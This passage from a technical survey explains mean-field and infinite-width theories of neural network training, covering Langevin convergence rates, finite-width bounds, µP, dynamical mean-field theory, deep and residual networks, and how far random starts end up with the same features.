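dm/dt = 4 − 2(1 + λ)m and dv/dt = 4/β − 4λv.

The table compares the two starts that gave different features without noise, the normal distribution N(0, 1) and the uniform distribution on (−1, 1).

| Time | Mean, both starts | Variance, normal start | Variance, uniform start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
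| 5 | 1.82 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The feature kernel, xx′ times the average of θ², ends at 3.41xx′ from both starts, whereas noiseless training gives 5xx′ from one and 4.33xx′ from the other. But the trained network computes 1.82x instead of 2x, and its risk is 0.033 instead of zero. Weight decay alone causes this bias in the linear example, but in a nonlinear network the noise would also shift the function, because spreading the neurons changes their average output.

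The function settles much sooner than the features. The distance of m from its final value halves every 0.3 units of time, while a neuron's initial displacement from the mean halves only every 3.5 units. Reducing λ to 0.001 nearly removes the bias, giving m = 1.998, but the initial displacement then halves only every 350 units. The final variance would also rise to 10 unless β increased a hundredfold. If training with weak weight decay stops when the loss levels off, the network may therefore still retain most of its initial distribution.

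Individual neurons never settle, although the population as a whole looks the same. After 20 units of time, the correlation between a neuron's old and new displacement has dropped to 0.02. Two snapshots of one network can therefore differ as much, neuron by neuron, as two networks from separate random starts.

### From convergence to a rate

The general theorem of Mei and colleagues assumes that the contributions of neurons are bounded, that V and U have four continuous derivatives and that λ is positive. Under these assumptions, the distribution converges to ρ* from every start with finite free energy. Such a start must have a density, so the neurons cannot all begin with the same parameters. The risk of ρ* exceeds the minimum of the risk plus the weight penalty by at most CD/β, where C is a constant and D is the number of parameters per neuron. To keep this bound fixed as D grows, β must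 grow in proportion to D.

They also combined this theorem with the finite-width bound. If N and 1/ε are both at least of order De^(CT), for another constant C, the network gets within any chosen margin of the lowest value after a training time T that does not depend on N. The theorem does not give T. They estimate heuristically that T grows exponentially with D in general, although they note that one can construct examples in which it stays bounded. If T does grow exponentially, the width that this argument requires grows doubly exponentially with D.

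Hu, Ren, Šiška and Szpruch developed the theory in a paper first circulated in 2019. According to *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Chizat, 2022), they named the process mean-field Langevin dynamics, proved that it converges to the unique minimizer under suitable conditions on the landscape, and noted that known results give a convergence rate when the noise is strong. Those results do not use the convexity of the risk, and ρ* is furthest from a good solution when the noise is strong.

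In early 2022, Chizat and, independently, Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (*Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*) used the same argument to remove the restriction to strong noise. The argument compares ρₜ with νₜ, the distribution proportional to exp(−βΨ_λ(θ; ρₜ)). The neurons would settle into νₜ if the landscape stopped changing. Nitanda and colleagues call νₜ the proximal Gibbs distribution. The two distributions coincide at the minimum.

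The argument needs two measures of how much ρ differs from ν. The relative entropy KL(ρ|ν) is the average over ρ of log(ρ/ν). The relative Fisher information I(ρ|ν) is the average of |∇ log(ρ/ν)|², so it measures how steeply the ratio of the densities varies. Diffusion and drift act only on such slopes. A log-Sobolev inequality with constant c states that, for every ρ,

KL(ρ|ν) ≤ I(ρ|ν)/(2c).

The inequality requires that if ρ is far from ν, the ratio ρ/ν has slopes on which the dynamics can act. It holds with a large c if ν is a single smooth hump, but only with a small c if ν has two humps with a deep gap between them. Suppose ν has half its mass in each hump, while ρ has 90 per cent in one and 10 per cent in the other, with the same shape as ν inside each. The ratio ρ/ν is then constant within each hump and varies only in the gap, where there are hardly any neurons. KL is 0.37 but I is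 tiny, so c must be tiny.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The free energy falls at the rate (2/β²) I(ρₜ|νₜ), which is the formula for its decrease rewritten with νₜ.
2. By the log-Sobolev inequality, this is at least (4c/β²) KL(ρₜ|νₜ).
3. Because the risk is convex, KL(ρₜ|νₜ) is at least β times the remaining gap F(ρₜ) − F(ρ*).

The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−4ct/β), provided the inequality holds with the same c for every νₜ. Convexity also gives KL(ρₜ|ρ*) ≤ β(F(ρₜ) − F(ρ*)), so the neuron distribution converges along with the free energy. In the example, every νₜ is a Gaussian of variance 1/(βλ), so c = βλ and the guaranteed rate is 4λ = 0.4.

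Nitanda and colleagues extended the result to training in discrete steps, where the gap shrinks exponentially down to a floor proportional to the step size. They also showed that, for a finite training set, KL(ρ|ν)/β is exactly a duality gap, the difference between the objective and a computable lower bound on its minimum. One can therefore estimate how far the objective is from its minimum without knowing the minimum. They tested this by training a tanh network of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples with five inputs each, and the objective and the lower bound nearly met by the end of training.

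Both papers require conditions that exclude the standard ReLU network, because its neurons' contributions are unbounded and not smooth. Chizat shows that neurons with the unbounded output (θ·x)² still satisfy the log-Sobolev condition if the loss has a bounded derivative and the weight decay is strong enough.

### Finite width at all times

Nitanda and colleagues pointed out that the finite-width error bound then available still grew exponentially with training time, which could spoil their convergence result. Noise makes a different kind of bound possible because each finite network also has a stationary distribution, which one can compare directly with ρ* instead of following the error from the start.

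With exact gradients and small steps, the joint density of all N neurons tends to a Gibbs distribution μ_N proportional to

exp(−βN [½R_N + (λ/2N) Σᵢ |θᵢ|²]),

where R_N is the risk of the finite network. This distribution minimizes the free energy per neuron among all joint distributions of N neurons. One candidate is N independent draws from ρ*. Their expected risk exceeds R(ρ*) by B/N, where B is the variance of a single neuron's contribution, averaged over inputs. The minimum for N neurons is therefore at most F(ρ*) + B/(2N). Convexity gives a matching bound from below, F(ρ*) plus 1/(βN) times the relative entropy between μ_N and N independent draws from ρ*. Together they imply that this relative entropy is at most βB/2.

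The bound covers all N neurons jointly and yet does not grow with N, so the share of a single neuron is at most βB/(2N). In the example βB/2 is 5, which makes the share at most 0.005 for 1,000 neurons. At any time t, the free energy per neuron exceeds F(ρ*) by at most

e^(−4c_N t/β) Δ₀ + B/(2N),

where Δ₀ is the initial gap of the finite network and c_N is the log-Sobolev constant of μ_N. The error due to width no longer grows with time. The remaining danger is that c_N might shrink as N grows, which would make wide networks slow to converge. *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality for the mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2024) rules this out. For convex risks with some further smoothness and structure, it proves the inequality with a constant that does not depend on N, following finite-width bounds that others had obtained in 2022 and 2024. *Convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2023)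 analyses finite width together with finite steps and stochastic gradients, again starting from log-Sobolev inequalities for the proximal Gibbs distributions.

Two wide networks that have trained for long enough are thus both close to N independent draws from the same ρ*, even if their initial distributions were different. In the example, the average of 1,000 neurons fluctuates around 1.82 with a standard deviation of 0.003. Truly independent draws would give 0.01. The fluctuations are smaller because all neurons respond to the shared error, which corrects the average but not the positions of single neurons. (Bounds for all times are also possible without noise, under other conditions.)

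### The price of forgetting

How long training must run depends on c, which Chizat bounds with two standard criteria. The weight penalty alone gives a Gaussian with c = βλ. Adding a landscape whose highest and lowest points differ by h multiplies c by at least e^(−βh). If the labels and the contributions of neurons lie between −1 and 1, then h is at most 4 for the squared loss, and the guaranteed convergence rate is 4λe^(−4β).

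With λ = 0.1 and β = 1, the gap is guaranteed to halve every 95 units of time. With β = 10, the guaranteed halving time is about 4 × 10¹⁷ units. Since the accuracy theorem requires β to grow in proportion to D, the guaranteed time grows exponentially with the number of parameters per neuron. This happens because the noise must carry neurons over the ridges between valleys of the landscape, and the waiting time grows exponentially with β times the height of the ridge. Without ridges, as in the example with target 2x, the rate stays at 4λ at every temperature.

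One remedy is to start with strong noise and reduce it gradually, as in simulated annealing. Chizat proved that if the temperature falls as a/log t, with a large enough, the risk plus weight penalty tends to its true minimum, without the bias from the entropy. The distribution follows the changing minimizer ρ* fairly quickly, but ρ* approaches the optimum so slowly that the bound on the remaining excess is of order log log t/log t. Extending training from a million to a trillion units of time reduces this bound by only 37 per cent. No faster schedule works in general, because neurons that do not interact each perform ordinary simulated annealing, and it has long been known that faster cooling can leave such a process in a local minimum that is not the global one.

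Particular problems can be much easier. Chizat tested annealing on a two-dimensional problem in which 50 particles had to reproduce a distribution with ten points. The temperature fell as 1/t, far faster than the theory allows, and the noise stopped after 800 steps. Averaged over ten runs, this gave a better result than training without noise, which left the particles stuck in poorer local minima. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics for Signed Measures via a Bilevel Approach* (2024) proves fast convergence to within a fixed factor of the lowest objective value, for a class of problems where that value is positive. One condition is that the height of the landscape is at most proportional to the objective. As training lowers the objective, the ridges shrink too, so the temperature can fall without trapping the neurons.

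Chizat stresses that the log-Sobolev analysis depends entirely on the noise. It leaves out whatever structure makes noiseless training succeed in practice, and the entropy term may make the network's predictions worse.

### Which features the noisy limit contains

A unique limit is of interest only if its neurons have learned something, and entropy favours neurons that spread evenly. Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, determined where the neurons end up when the target depends on only a few directions of the input. The inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, and the target is

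f*(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ s(uⱼ·x), with j running from 1 to M,

for unknown unit vectors uⱼ and positive weights aⱼ that add up to one. This is a multi-index model, or a single-index model if M = 1. The learner is an infinitely wide network with the same activation function s. Its neurons are unit vectors that start evenly spread over the sphere, its output weights are fixed, and it trains on n noisy examples.

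If the temperature is low and n is large, the stationary distribution consists of M narrow spikes, one around each uⱼ, and the fraction of neurons in each spike is close to aⱼ. The neurons thus recover both the hidden directions and their weights, although the entropy term penalizes concentration. The spikes disappear when the temperature rises past a value of order 1.

With a single hidden direction u, the result depends on the activation function s, which can be expanded in Hermite polynomials, the natural polynomials for Gaussian inputs. If the lowest non-constant term in the expansion has odd degree k, the neurons gather around u. If k is even, the theorem shows only that they gather near u or −u, because this leading term has the same value for both.

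The concentration also improves predictions. Shang and colleagues prove that if the temperature is at most of order 1/n, the squared error of the trained network is of order d/n for one direction and Md/n for M directions, up to logarithmic factors. Standard methods that keep the random initial features have an error of order at least dᵏ/n. For d = 100 and k = 3, d is 100 and dᵏ is a million. The feature kernel of the trained network stays a fixed distance from the initial one as n grows, so training is not lazy.

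The distribution of the hidden weights, considered separately from the output weights, determines the feature kernel. The learned features are defined as the leading eigenfunctions of this kernel, so two runs with the same feature kernel have the same learned features. In the multi-index model, M(d + 1) of these features are enough to represent the target with negligible error.

These results concern the end of training, and the guaranteed time to get there is of order eⁿ, because the best error rate requires a temperature of about 1/n. The constants in the bound for M directions also get worse quickly if two hidden directions nearly coincide, or if M is large and the directions are not almost perpendicular to one another. The network must also use the right activation function. Shang and colleagues construct a single-index target with a different activation function, for which this network's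 error does not vanish however many examples it is trained on.

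## From 2019: networks with several hidden layers

Most of the results so far concern networks with one hidden layer. In 2019, several groups began looking for a counterpart of the neuron distribution in deeper networks. The most direct extension puts a factor of 1/N in every layer. It has a deterministic limit, but with independent initial weights, all the neurons in a middle layer can end up computing the same function. Theories based on µP avoid this problem. They predict the feature kernel of every layer and the distribution of the neurons' activations, but not the individual weights between hidden layers.

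### A weight that belongs to two neurons

With two hidden layers of width N, the network is

h₁ᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x, h₂ⱼ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ s(h₁ᵢ(x)), f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ aⱼ s(h₂ⱼ(x)).

The quantities h are pre-activations, the weighted sums to which a neuron applies the activation function s.

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron is a point in a parameter space of fixed dimension. With several hidden layers of N neurons each, a neuron in the second layer has N incoming weights, so the dimension of its parameter space grows with N, and the distribution of neurons has no fixed space in which to converge. Treating the N² weights between the first two layers as separate particles doesn't work either. The motion of the weight Wⱼᵢ depends on the activation of neuron i in the first layer and on the error signal that reaches neuron j in the second. It is therefore coupled to every other weight in its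 row and column of the matrix.

The risk is also generally no longer convex in the distributions of both layers' neurons together, although Nguyen (2019), in *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks*, points out that it remains convex in the distribution of second-layer neurons if the first layer is fixed. Convergence proofs that rely on convexity, such as those for noisy training, therefore do not apply to these networks.

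### Neurons as functions

Nguyen's solution was to describe neuron j of the second layer by a function Fⱼ(w), the average weight that it gives to first-layer neurons with parameters w. The actual weights scatter around Fⱼ, but the scatter cancels in a sum over many neurons. For large N,

h₂ⱼ(x) ≈ ∫ Fⱼ(w) s(w·x) dρ₁(w),

where ρ₁ is the distribution of first-layer neurons. A second distribution, over pairs of a function F and an output weight a, describes the second layer. In a third layer, neurons would be functions of such functions.

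The derivative of f with respect to Wⱼᵢ contains a factor of 1/N², so the learning rate for these weights needs a factor of N², compared with N for the input and output weights. Nguyen derived the equations of motion heuristically and called the work "mathematically non-rigorous".

Nguyen tested the prediction by training networks with two to four hidden layers, at widths from 100 to 1,600 on MNIST and from 200 to 2,400 on CIFAR-10. Loss and error curves from networks of different widths moved closer together as the width grew. This held throughout training, even where the networks overfitted. A network with three hidden layers of 800 neurons misclassified about 43 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, so the scaling still allowed substantial learning. But the experiments compared only losses and error rates, not the neurons.

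### Labels that never change

Two rigorous approaches followed. In *A Mean-Field Limit for Certain Deep Neural Networks*, Araújo, Oliveira and Yukimura (2019) tracked the distribution of paths through the network, with one neuron per layer in each path. Their proof assumed that the initial weights were independent and that the first and last layers were not trained.

Nguyen and Pham (2020), in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*, removed these restrictions with a device they call a neuronal embedding. Every neuron draws a random label from a fixed probability space, one space for each layer, and keeps it throughout training. A label could be, for example, a number between 0 and 1. A weight between two hidden layers is then a function of time and of two labels,

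Wⱼᵢ(t) = W(t, cᵢ, c′ⱼ).

A network of width N corresponds to N labels per layer. In the limit, averages over labels replace the sums over neurons, and the functions W(t, ·, ·) obey a deterministic system of ordinary differential equations. Each random initialization samples its own labels, but the weights always follow the same functions. One initial distribution can have several embeddings, but Nguyen and Pham show that all of them predict the same distribution for the trained weights.

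They also bound the root-mean-square distance between a finite network's weights and their limiting values. The bound is of order N^(−c) + ε^c, up to a logarithmic factor, until a fixed time T, where ε is the step size. The exponent c is below 1/2 and depends neither on T nor on the number of layers. However, the bound is of little use at practical widths because its failure probability includes a term like N exp(−N^(1/52)). If the unspecified constants were 1, this term would fall below 1 only for widths beyond about 10¹²⁸. Nguyen's experiments showed close agreement at widths of several hundred.

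### Middle layers with identical neurons

Suppose x is a single number, and half of the neurons in a layer compute s(x) while the other half compute s(−x), where s is the ReLU. Each neuron in the next layer has independent incoming weights with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Under 1/N scaling, its pre-activation is an average of N terms and therefore close to (s(x) + s(−x))/2 = |x|/2, so at the start of training all neurons in this next layer compute nearly the same function. For example, at x = 1 and N = 10,000, their pre-activations have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.007.

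Training does not separate the neurons within a middle hidden layer. The error signal that reaches each neuron is an average over its N outgoing weights, so it is also nearly the same for every neuron in the layer. Neurons in the first hidden layer do differ, because each has its own weights on a fixed number of inputs. Neurons in the last hidden layer also differ, because each has its own output weight and its error signal is not averaged over many weights.

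Araújo and colleagues first noticed this degeneracy, and Nguyen and Pham later derived exact conditions for it. The initial weights must be independent, and the initial biases within a layer must be equal.

- With three or more hidden layers, all neurons of any hidden layer other than the first and last compute the same function, at every training time, in the limit of infinite width. Nguyen and Pham count the output as a layer, so in their notation this concerns layers 2 to L − 2 for L ≥ 4.
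- With four or more hidden layers and no regularization, all the weights between two such middle layers shift by the same amount. A matrix of N² weights then has effectively one trainable parameter. In their notation, these are the weights of layers 3 to L − 2 for L ≥ 5.

Random initial biases help only a little, because the function a middle neuron computes then depends on nothing about that neuron except its initial bias.

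A degenerate layer passes on a single number for each input. Two random starts produce the same number, so their features are reproducible but very limited. If the initial weights average zero, each average over 10,000 neurons also shrinks the signal by a factor of about 100, and three such layers shrink it about a millionfold. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the failure of standard mean-field scaling in deep networks to vanishing signals and gradients.

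Nguyen's networks also started from independent weights and equal biases, so the agreement between their loss curves does not show that their middle layers contained varied features. However, a fully collapsed layer would pass on only one number per image, which is little information for distinguishing ten classes. This suggests that the collapse was incomplete at these widths.

### How to keep the neurons different

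One remedy is to correlate the initial weights. In the example with s(x) and s(−x), a neuron in the next layer could give weight p to all neurons of one kind and weight q to all neurons of the other. Its pre-activation would be (p s(x) + q s(−x))/2, and neurons with different p and q would compute different functions at any width. In Nguyen's description, independent weights make every Fⱼ the same constant, while correlated weights give each neuron its own function.

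In *Modeling from Features*, Fang, Lee, Yang and Zhang (2020) instead changed the architecture by adding a skip connection that carries the first layer's features directly to a layer near the output.

µP keeps independent weights with mean zero but divides the sums between hidden layers by √N. Only the output keeps its factor of 1/N. A sum of N independent terms divided by √N does not average out, so in the example the pre-activations at x = 1 have a standard deviation of 0.71 at every width. The table gives orders of magnitude for N = 10,000 when the trainable numbers Wⱼᵢ start at order 1.

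| | 1/N in every layer | µP |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of a sum between hidden layers | 1/N | 1/√N |
| Initial differences between neurons' pre-activations | 0.01 | 1 |
| Movement of a single Wⱼᵢ during training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Resulting change in a pre-activation | 1 | 1 |

Under µP, each weight between hidden layers barely changes, but the features still change because the updates correlate with the activations of the layer below.

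### Dynamical mean-field theory

A description of the µP limit must allow neurons in the same layer to differ from each other, even though the random weight matrices have infinitely many entries. This is simple at the random start because, as Huang and Deng explain, Neal's Gaussian limit applies layer by layer, and the covariance of each layer follows from the layer below. In a wide, untrained ReLU network without biases, two perpendicular inputs therefore produce activation vectors with a cosine of 0.32 in the first hidden layer and 0.49 in the second, for practically every random start.

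Training complicates this because it makes the activations depend on the weights they pass through. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, solved the problem with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered materials. Their result agrees with the infinite-width process that Yang and Hu had found by a different method.

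The network divides the sums between hidden layers by √N and the output by γN, where γ is a positive constant, and its learning rate is proportional to γ²N. Each layer has two kernels, which are tables of averages over its neurons. The feature kernel Φ(x, t; x′, t′) is the average of s(h(x, t)) s(h(x′, t′)), and it now covers pairs of training times as well as pairs of inputs. The gradient kernel G is the corresponding average of g(x, t) g(x′, t′), where g = γN ∂f/∂h measures how strongly the output depends on a neuron's pre-activation. The theory has four steps.

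1. In a very wide layer, both kernels are averages over many nearly independent neurons, so they become deterministic.

2. Given the kernels, one can write down the history of a single neuron. Its pre-activation is the part that comes from the initial weights plus the part that comes from their accumulated updates,

   h(x, t) = [initial weights] + γ ∫₀ᵗ E[δ(x′, t′) g(x′, t′) Φ(x, t; x′, t′)] dt′.

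Here Φ is the kernel of the layer below, E averages over the training examples x′, and δ is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For the squared loss, δ = 2(y − f). The error signal g satisfies a similar equation with the kernel G of the layer above.

3. The part from the initial weights consists of a Gaussian random function with covariance Φ and an echo. A neuron's error signal travels back through its incoming weights and shifts the neurons below, and this shift returns through the same weights. The echo through one weight is only of order 1/N, but it contains the square of that weight. The N echoes therefore do not cancel, and their sum is of order 1. A deterministic response function gives the strength of the echo.

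4. All neurons of a layer are independent draws from this one random process. Averaging over the process must give back the kernels and response functions that went into it.

The last step makes the theory self-consistent and also suggests how to solve it numerically. One guesses the kernels, draws many sample neurons, solves the equation for each, averages the results to get better kernels, and repeats until the kernels stop changing. This takes a lot of computation because, with 100 examples and 100 training steps, each kernel is a table of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers.

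The kernels also determine the output, which obeys ∂f(x)/∂t = E[δ(x′) Mₜ(x, x′)]. The tangent kernel Mₜ is the sum, over all layers of weights, of Φ for the layer below times G for the layer above. Φ is x·x′ for the input weights, and G is 1 for the output weights. A network with one hidden layer has no matrix between hidden layers, so there is no echo, and each neuron's own initial parameters determine its history, as in the 2018 theory.

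### One parameter between lazy and feature learning

The constant γ is the inverse of the factor by which Mei and colleagues multiplied the output of a mean-field network, so a small γ means lazy training. The factor γ² in the learning rate keeps the initial speed of fitting the same for every γ. As γ goes to zero, the integral in the neuron's equation and the echo vanish, and the kernels keep their initial values. At width N = 10,000, dividing the output by √N corresponds to γ = 0.01.

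Suppose that in the earlier linear network, with contributions aᵢwᵢx and target 2x, all weights start with variance 1 and the output has an extra factor of 1/γ. Training then stops when the average of aᵢwᵢ reaches 2γ. At that point, the average of wᵢ², which determines the feature kernel, is exactly √(1 + 4γ²).

| γ | Average of w² at the start | Average of w² at the end | Estimate 1 + 2γ² |
|---|---|---|---|
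| 0.01 | 1 | 1.0002 | 1.0002 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.08 | 19 |

All four networks compute 2x. The last column shows the lowest-order correction to the lazy limit. This correction works well for small γ but fails once the features change substantially. Bordelon and Pehlevan likewise found that such corrections can break down in nonlinear networks where the full theory remains accurate.

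*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that researchers now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

### What two random starts share

The theory predicts that two very wide µP networks with the same initial distribution and training data will have the same output at every time and the same feature and gradient kernels in every layer. It also predicts that they will have the same distribution of activations, which equal kernels alone don't guarantee. For example, if a tenth of the neurons in some layer of one network are active on one input but not another, the same will be true of about a tenth of the neurons in that layer of the other network.

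Each neuron's history remains random because it depends on that neuron's own Gaussian draws. The weights between hidden layers also remain random, even after the neurons are reordered. At N = 10,000, these weights move by about one per cent of their initial size, so two trained matrices are almost as independent as they were at the start. A union bound over all reorderings of both layers shows that even the best one is very unlikely to raise the correlation between two independent Gaussian matrices above about 0.06. With one hidden layer, neurons can be compared by their weights, but in deeper networks they have to be compared by their activations on a set of inputs.

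The order of the training data can also matter, unless the steps are so small that its effect averages out, as in the 2018 limit. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024) extends dynamical mean-field theory to transformers and treats the sequence of batches as given, without averaging over it. Two runs with large steps and different batches can therefore follow different deterministic limits, and their features may differ for reasons unrelated to the random initialization.

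### Global minima in deep networks

Nguyen and Pham proved that training reaches a global minimum, if it converges in a suitable sense, for networks with one or two hidden layers and independent initial weights. With more layers, the degeneracy blocks their argument. Pham and Nguyen's *A Note on the Global Convergence of Multilayer Neural Networks* extends the result to any depth by starting from correlated weights that have a property called bidirectional diversity. In an infinitely wide layer, a neuron's incoming weights are a function of the labels in the layer below, and its outgoing weights are a function of the labels in the layer above. Bidirectional diversity means that, for any pair of such functions, some neuron's incoming and outgoing weights come arbitrarily close to that pair.

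The proof has three parts:

- Diversity survives for any finite time. The equations of motion can run backwards, so for every pair of weight functions at time T there is an initial pair that leads to it. Nearby initial pairs lead to nearby results, and the initial distribution has some mass near every pair.
- Diverse weights produce diverse features. Layer by layer, the pre-activations come arbitrarily close to any function of the input, up to the last hidden layer.
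- If training converges, the output weights stop moving, so the remaining error is uncorrelated with every neuron in the last hidden layer. Because these neurons are so varied, the error must then average to zero at every input.

The theorem assumes bounded activation functions such as tanh, bounded inputs and a loss with a bounded derivative, which excludes the plain squared loss. It also assumes that the weights converge in a particular sense, but it doesn't require the loss to be convex. If the target is a function of the input, and the derivative of the loss is zero only where the loss is zero, the final loss is zero.

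Chen, Yang, Zhao and Gu (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks under µP Parametrization*, obtained a comparable result without specially correlated weights. They studied infinitely wide networks of any depth that start from independent Gaussian weights and train by stochastic gradient descent under µP. Under mild conditions on the activation function, the features move substantially away from their initial values, and the feature vectors of different training examples remain linearly independent. If training converges, it therefore reaches a global minimum of the training loss. This is because the gradient with respect to the output weights is a sum of the feature vectors, each weighted by the error on its example, and a sum of linearly independent vectors is zero only if every weight is zero.

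Like Chizat and Bach's theorem for one hidden layer, these results do not show that training converges or how long it takes. They also leave open which of the many global minima training reaches, and therefore which features the network ends up with. *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (2026) points out that earlier work treated the existence of the µP limit and the identifiability of its parameter distribution separately, and aims to connect them in one chain of theorems.

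### Residual networks, where depth acts as width

In a residual network, or ResNet, each block adds a small correction to a running list of d numbers. With L blocks of N neurons each, block k computes

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (α/(LN)) Σⱼ φ(xₖ; θₖⱼ),

where φ is the contribution of one neuron and α is a constant. Every neuron reads from this list and writes back to it. If d stays fixed, a neuron has a fixed number of parameters, and no weight belongs to two neurons. This brings back the description by a distribution of particles.

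Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, shows that such a network behaves as if it were infinitely wide once it is deep enough, whatever the actual width of its blocks. When L is large, one block hardly changes x, so many consecutive blocks receive almost the same input. Their contributions add up like those of one wide layer. In the limit, x follows the differential equation

dx/dτ = α ∫ φ(x; θ) dρ_τ(θ),

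where τ runs from 0 at the first block to 1 at the last, and each depth τ has its own neuron distribution ρ_τ. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the output differs from its limit by an error of order

1/L + 1/√(LN).

The term 1/L comes from replacing a continuous path with L steps, and 1/√(LN) comes from sampling a finite number of neurons. The total number of hidden neurons, LN, plays the role that N plays in a network with one hidden layer. With 1,000 blocks of ten neurons each, the two terms are 0.001 and 0.01. Even with one neuron per block, the second term is only about 0.03.

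If α stays of order 1, the features change by as much as they can without becoming unstable. If α grows without bound, the limit becomes lazy. For blocks with one hidden layer of neurons, Chizat also works out the dependence on d and replaces the sampling term with √d/√(LN). With d = 1,000, 100 blocks and 4,000 neurons per block, this term is 0.05, compared with 0.01 for 1/L. In experiments, the errors shrank at the predicted rates.

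Two deep residual networks with different random initializations should therefore have similar neurons at similar depths, but not necessarily in the same block. If each block has only a few neurons, a neuron's counterpart may well be several blocks earlier or later, so comparing block 50 in one network with block 50 in the other could miss it.

The theorem keeps d fixed, whereas practitioners usually increase it as they enlarge the rest of the network. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* studies residual networks under depth-µP, which extends µP to growing depth. It derives a limiting description of training when each residual block has a single layer.

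### Transformers with many heads

A transformer's attention layer contains several heads. Each head computes a key and a query, both lists of n numbers, for every position in a text. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, which determines how much information the head takes from the second position for use at the first. The layer adds up the results of its heads.

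*Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* derives equations for training by stochastic gradient descent as the number of heads goes to infinity. The heads take the place of neurons. Each head follows its own random process, driven by kernels that are averages over all heads.

Making heads larger does not have the same effect as adding more heads if the scores are divided by the head size n, as in µP. Each score is then an average of n products, and with independent initial weights it approaches the same value in every head as n grows. All heads would then attend to the same positions, for the same reason that all neurons in a middle layer can end up computing the same function. If n stays fixed while the number of heads grows, the scores continue to differ between heads, and two random starts should produce the same distribution of attention patterns, though in a different order.

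## From 2020: how long a finite network stays close to the limit

The limits for both single-hidden-layer and deep networks describe what happens as the width N goes to infinity. A real network has a fixed width and can move away from the limit as training goes on. The 2018 bound on the distance between the network and its limit grows exponentially with training time. Researchers have since found cases where the distance stays small for much longer than this bound guarantees, and in some cases forever. Most of this work concerns networks with one hidden layer.

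### Fluctuations of order 1/√N

At the random start the neurons are independent, so for large N the central limit theorem makes their sampling error of order 1/√N Gaussian. During training the neurons influence each other, and the theorem for independent draws no longer applies. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos followed up their 2018 limit theorem with a central limit theorem for trained networks. For large N, the neuron distribution of a finite network at time t is approximately

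ρₜ + ηₜ/√N,

where ηₜ is random and Gaussian. It is positive where the network has more neurons than the limit predicts and negative where it has fewer. Their earlier theorem had no convergence rate, and this one supplies it: four times as many neurons halve the typical deviation.

The fluctuation ηₜ obeys a linear equation. The limiting velocity carries surpluses and shortages of neurons through parameter space, and these change the network's output and therefore the force on every neuron. The random choice of training examples keeps adding noise. The theorem holds up to any fixed training time, with a number of steps proportional to N. It requires a smooth, bounded activation function, bounded data and bounded initial parameters.

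Two runs from different random starts agree in the limit, and this result also predicts how much they differ at finite N. Suppose that, at N = 10,000, the average of some smooth function over the neurons typically deviates from the limit by 0.01. Two runs with independent random starts and independent training examples then typically differ by √2 times as much, or 0.014. At N = 40,000 they should differ by 0.007.

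### Width first or time first

Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2020), in *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*, studied what happens to these fluctuations after long training. They considered exact gradient descent on a finite training set, so the only randomness comes from the initialization. They compared the output's deviation from the limit with the error of N fresh, independent draws from the limiting distribution. In several settings, they proved that this resampling error controls the long-run deviation. If the infinite network eventually fits the training data exactly, the deviation vanishes in the long run at the scale of 1/√N.

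The earlier example with neurons θᵢx and target 2x behaves this way. The average of 10,000 fresh draws from its limiting distribution would differ from 2 by about 0.01, whereas the trained network's average is exactly 2.

Chen and colleagues first let the width go to infinity, then the training time. At a fixed time, a wide enough network deviates so little that the linear equation describes the deviation completely. In practice the width is fixed and training continues, so small terms that the linear equation leaves out can build up. Glasgow and Bruna note two further limitations. The long-time result assumes that the loss falls at least as fast as t^(−4), and its constant depends on an eigenvalue that may shrink as the training set grows.

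Near a saddle point, the two orders of limits give different answers. Suppose that a deviation starts at 1/√N and grows as e^t. At any fixed time it is e^t/√N, which vanishes as N grows. But at any fixed width it reaches order one at

t = ½ ln N,

which is 4.6 for N = 10,000 and 6.9 for N = 1,000,000. A hundred times as many neurons therefore delay the separation by only 2.3 units of time. To postpone it until t = 20, the network would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ neurons.

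### How a saddle can separate two random starts

A symmetric problem can have two equally useful features. Suppose a neuron's parameter θ has valleys at −1 and +1 and a ridge at 0, and neurons near the ridge move away from it at velocity θ. If the initial distribution is also symmetric, half of the neurons in the infinite network end up in each valley.

In a finite network, the other parameters of the N neurons are a random sample, which tilts the otherwise symmetric landscape in the same direction for every neuron. If the tilt adds 1/√N to the velocity, the ridge moves to −1/√N, and every neuron that starts above it goes to +1. The table shows the outcome if the initial values of θ are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation only 0.001.

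| Width N | Position of the ridge | Expected share of neurons that end at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.01 | practically 100% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.001 | 84% |
| 100,000,000 | −0.0001 | 54% |
| infinite | 0 | 50% |

Another random start may tilt the landscape the other way, and then practically all 10,000 neurons end at −1. The two networks would have opposite features, although the limit predicts the same even mixture for both. This calculation leaves out the stabilizing effect of the shared error, which counteracts a lopsided population if it changes the output. That effect is absent if both populations compute the same function, as the two opposite triangles of ReLU neurons do.

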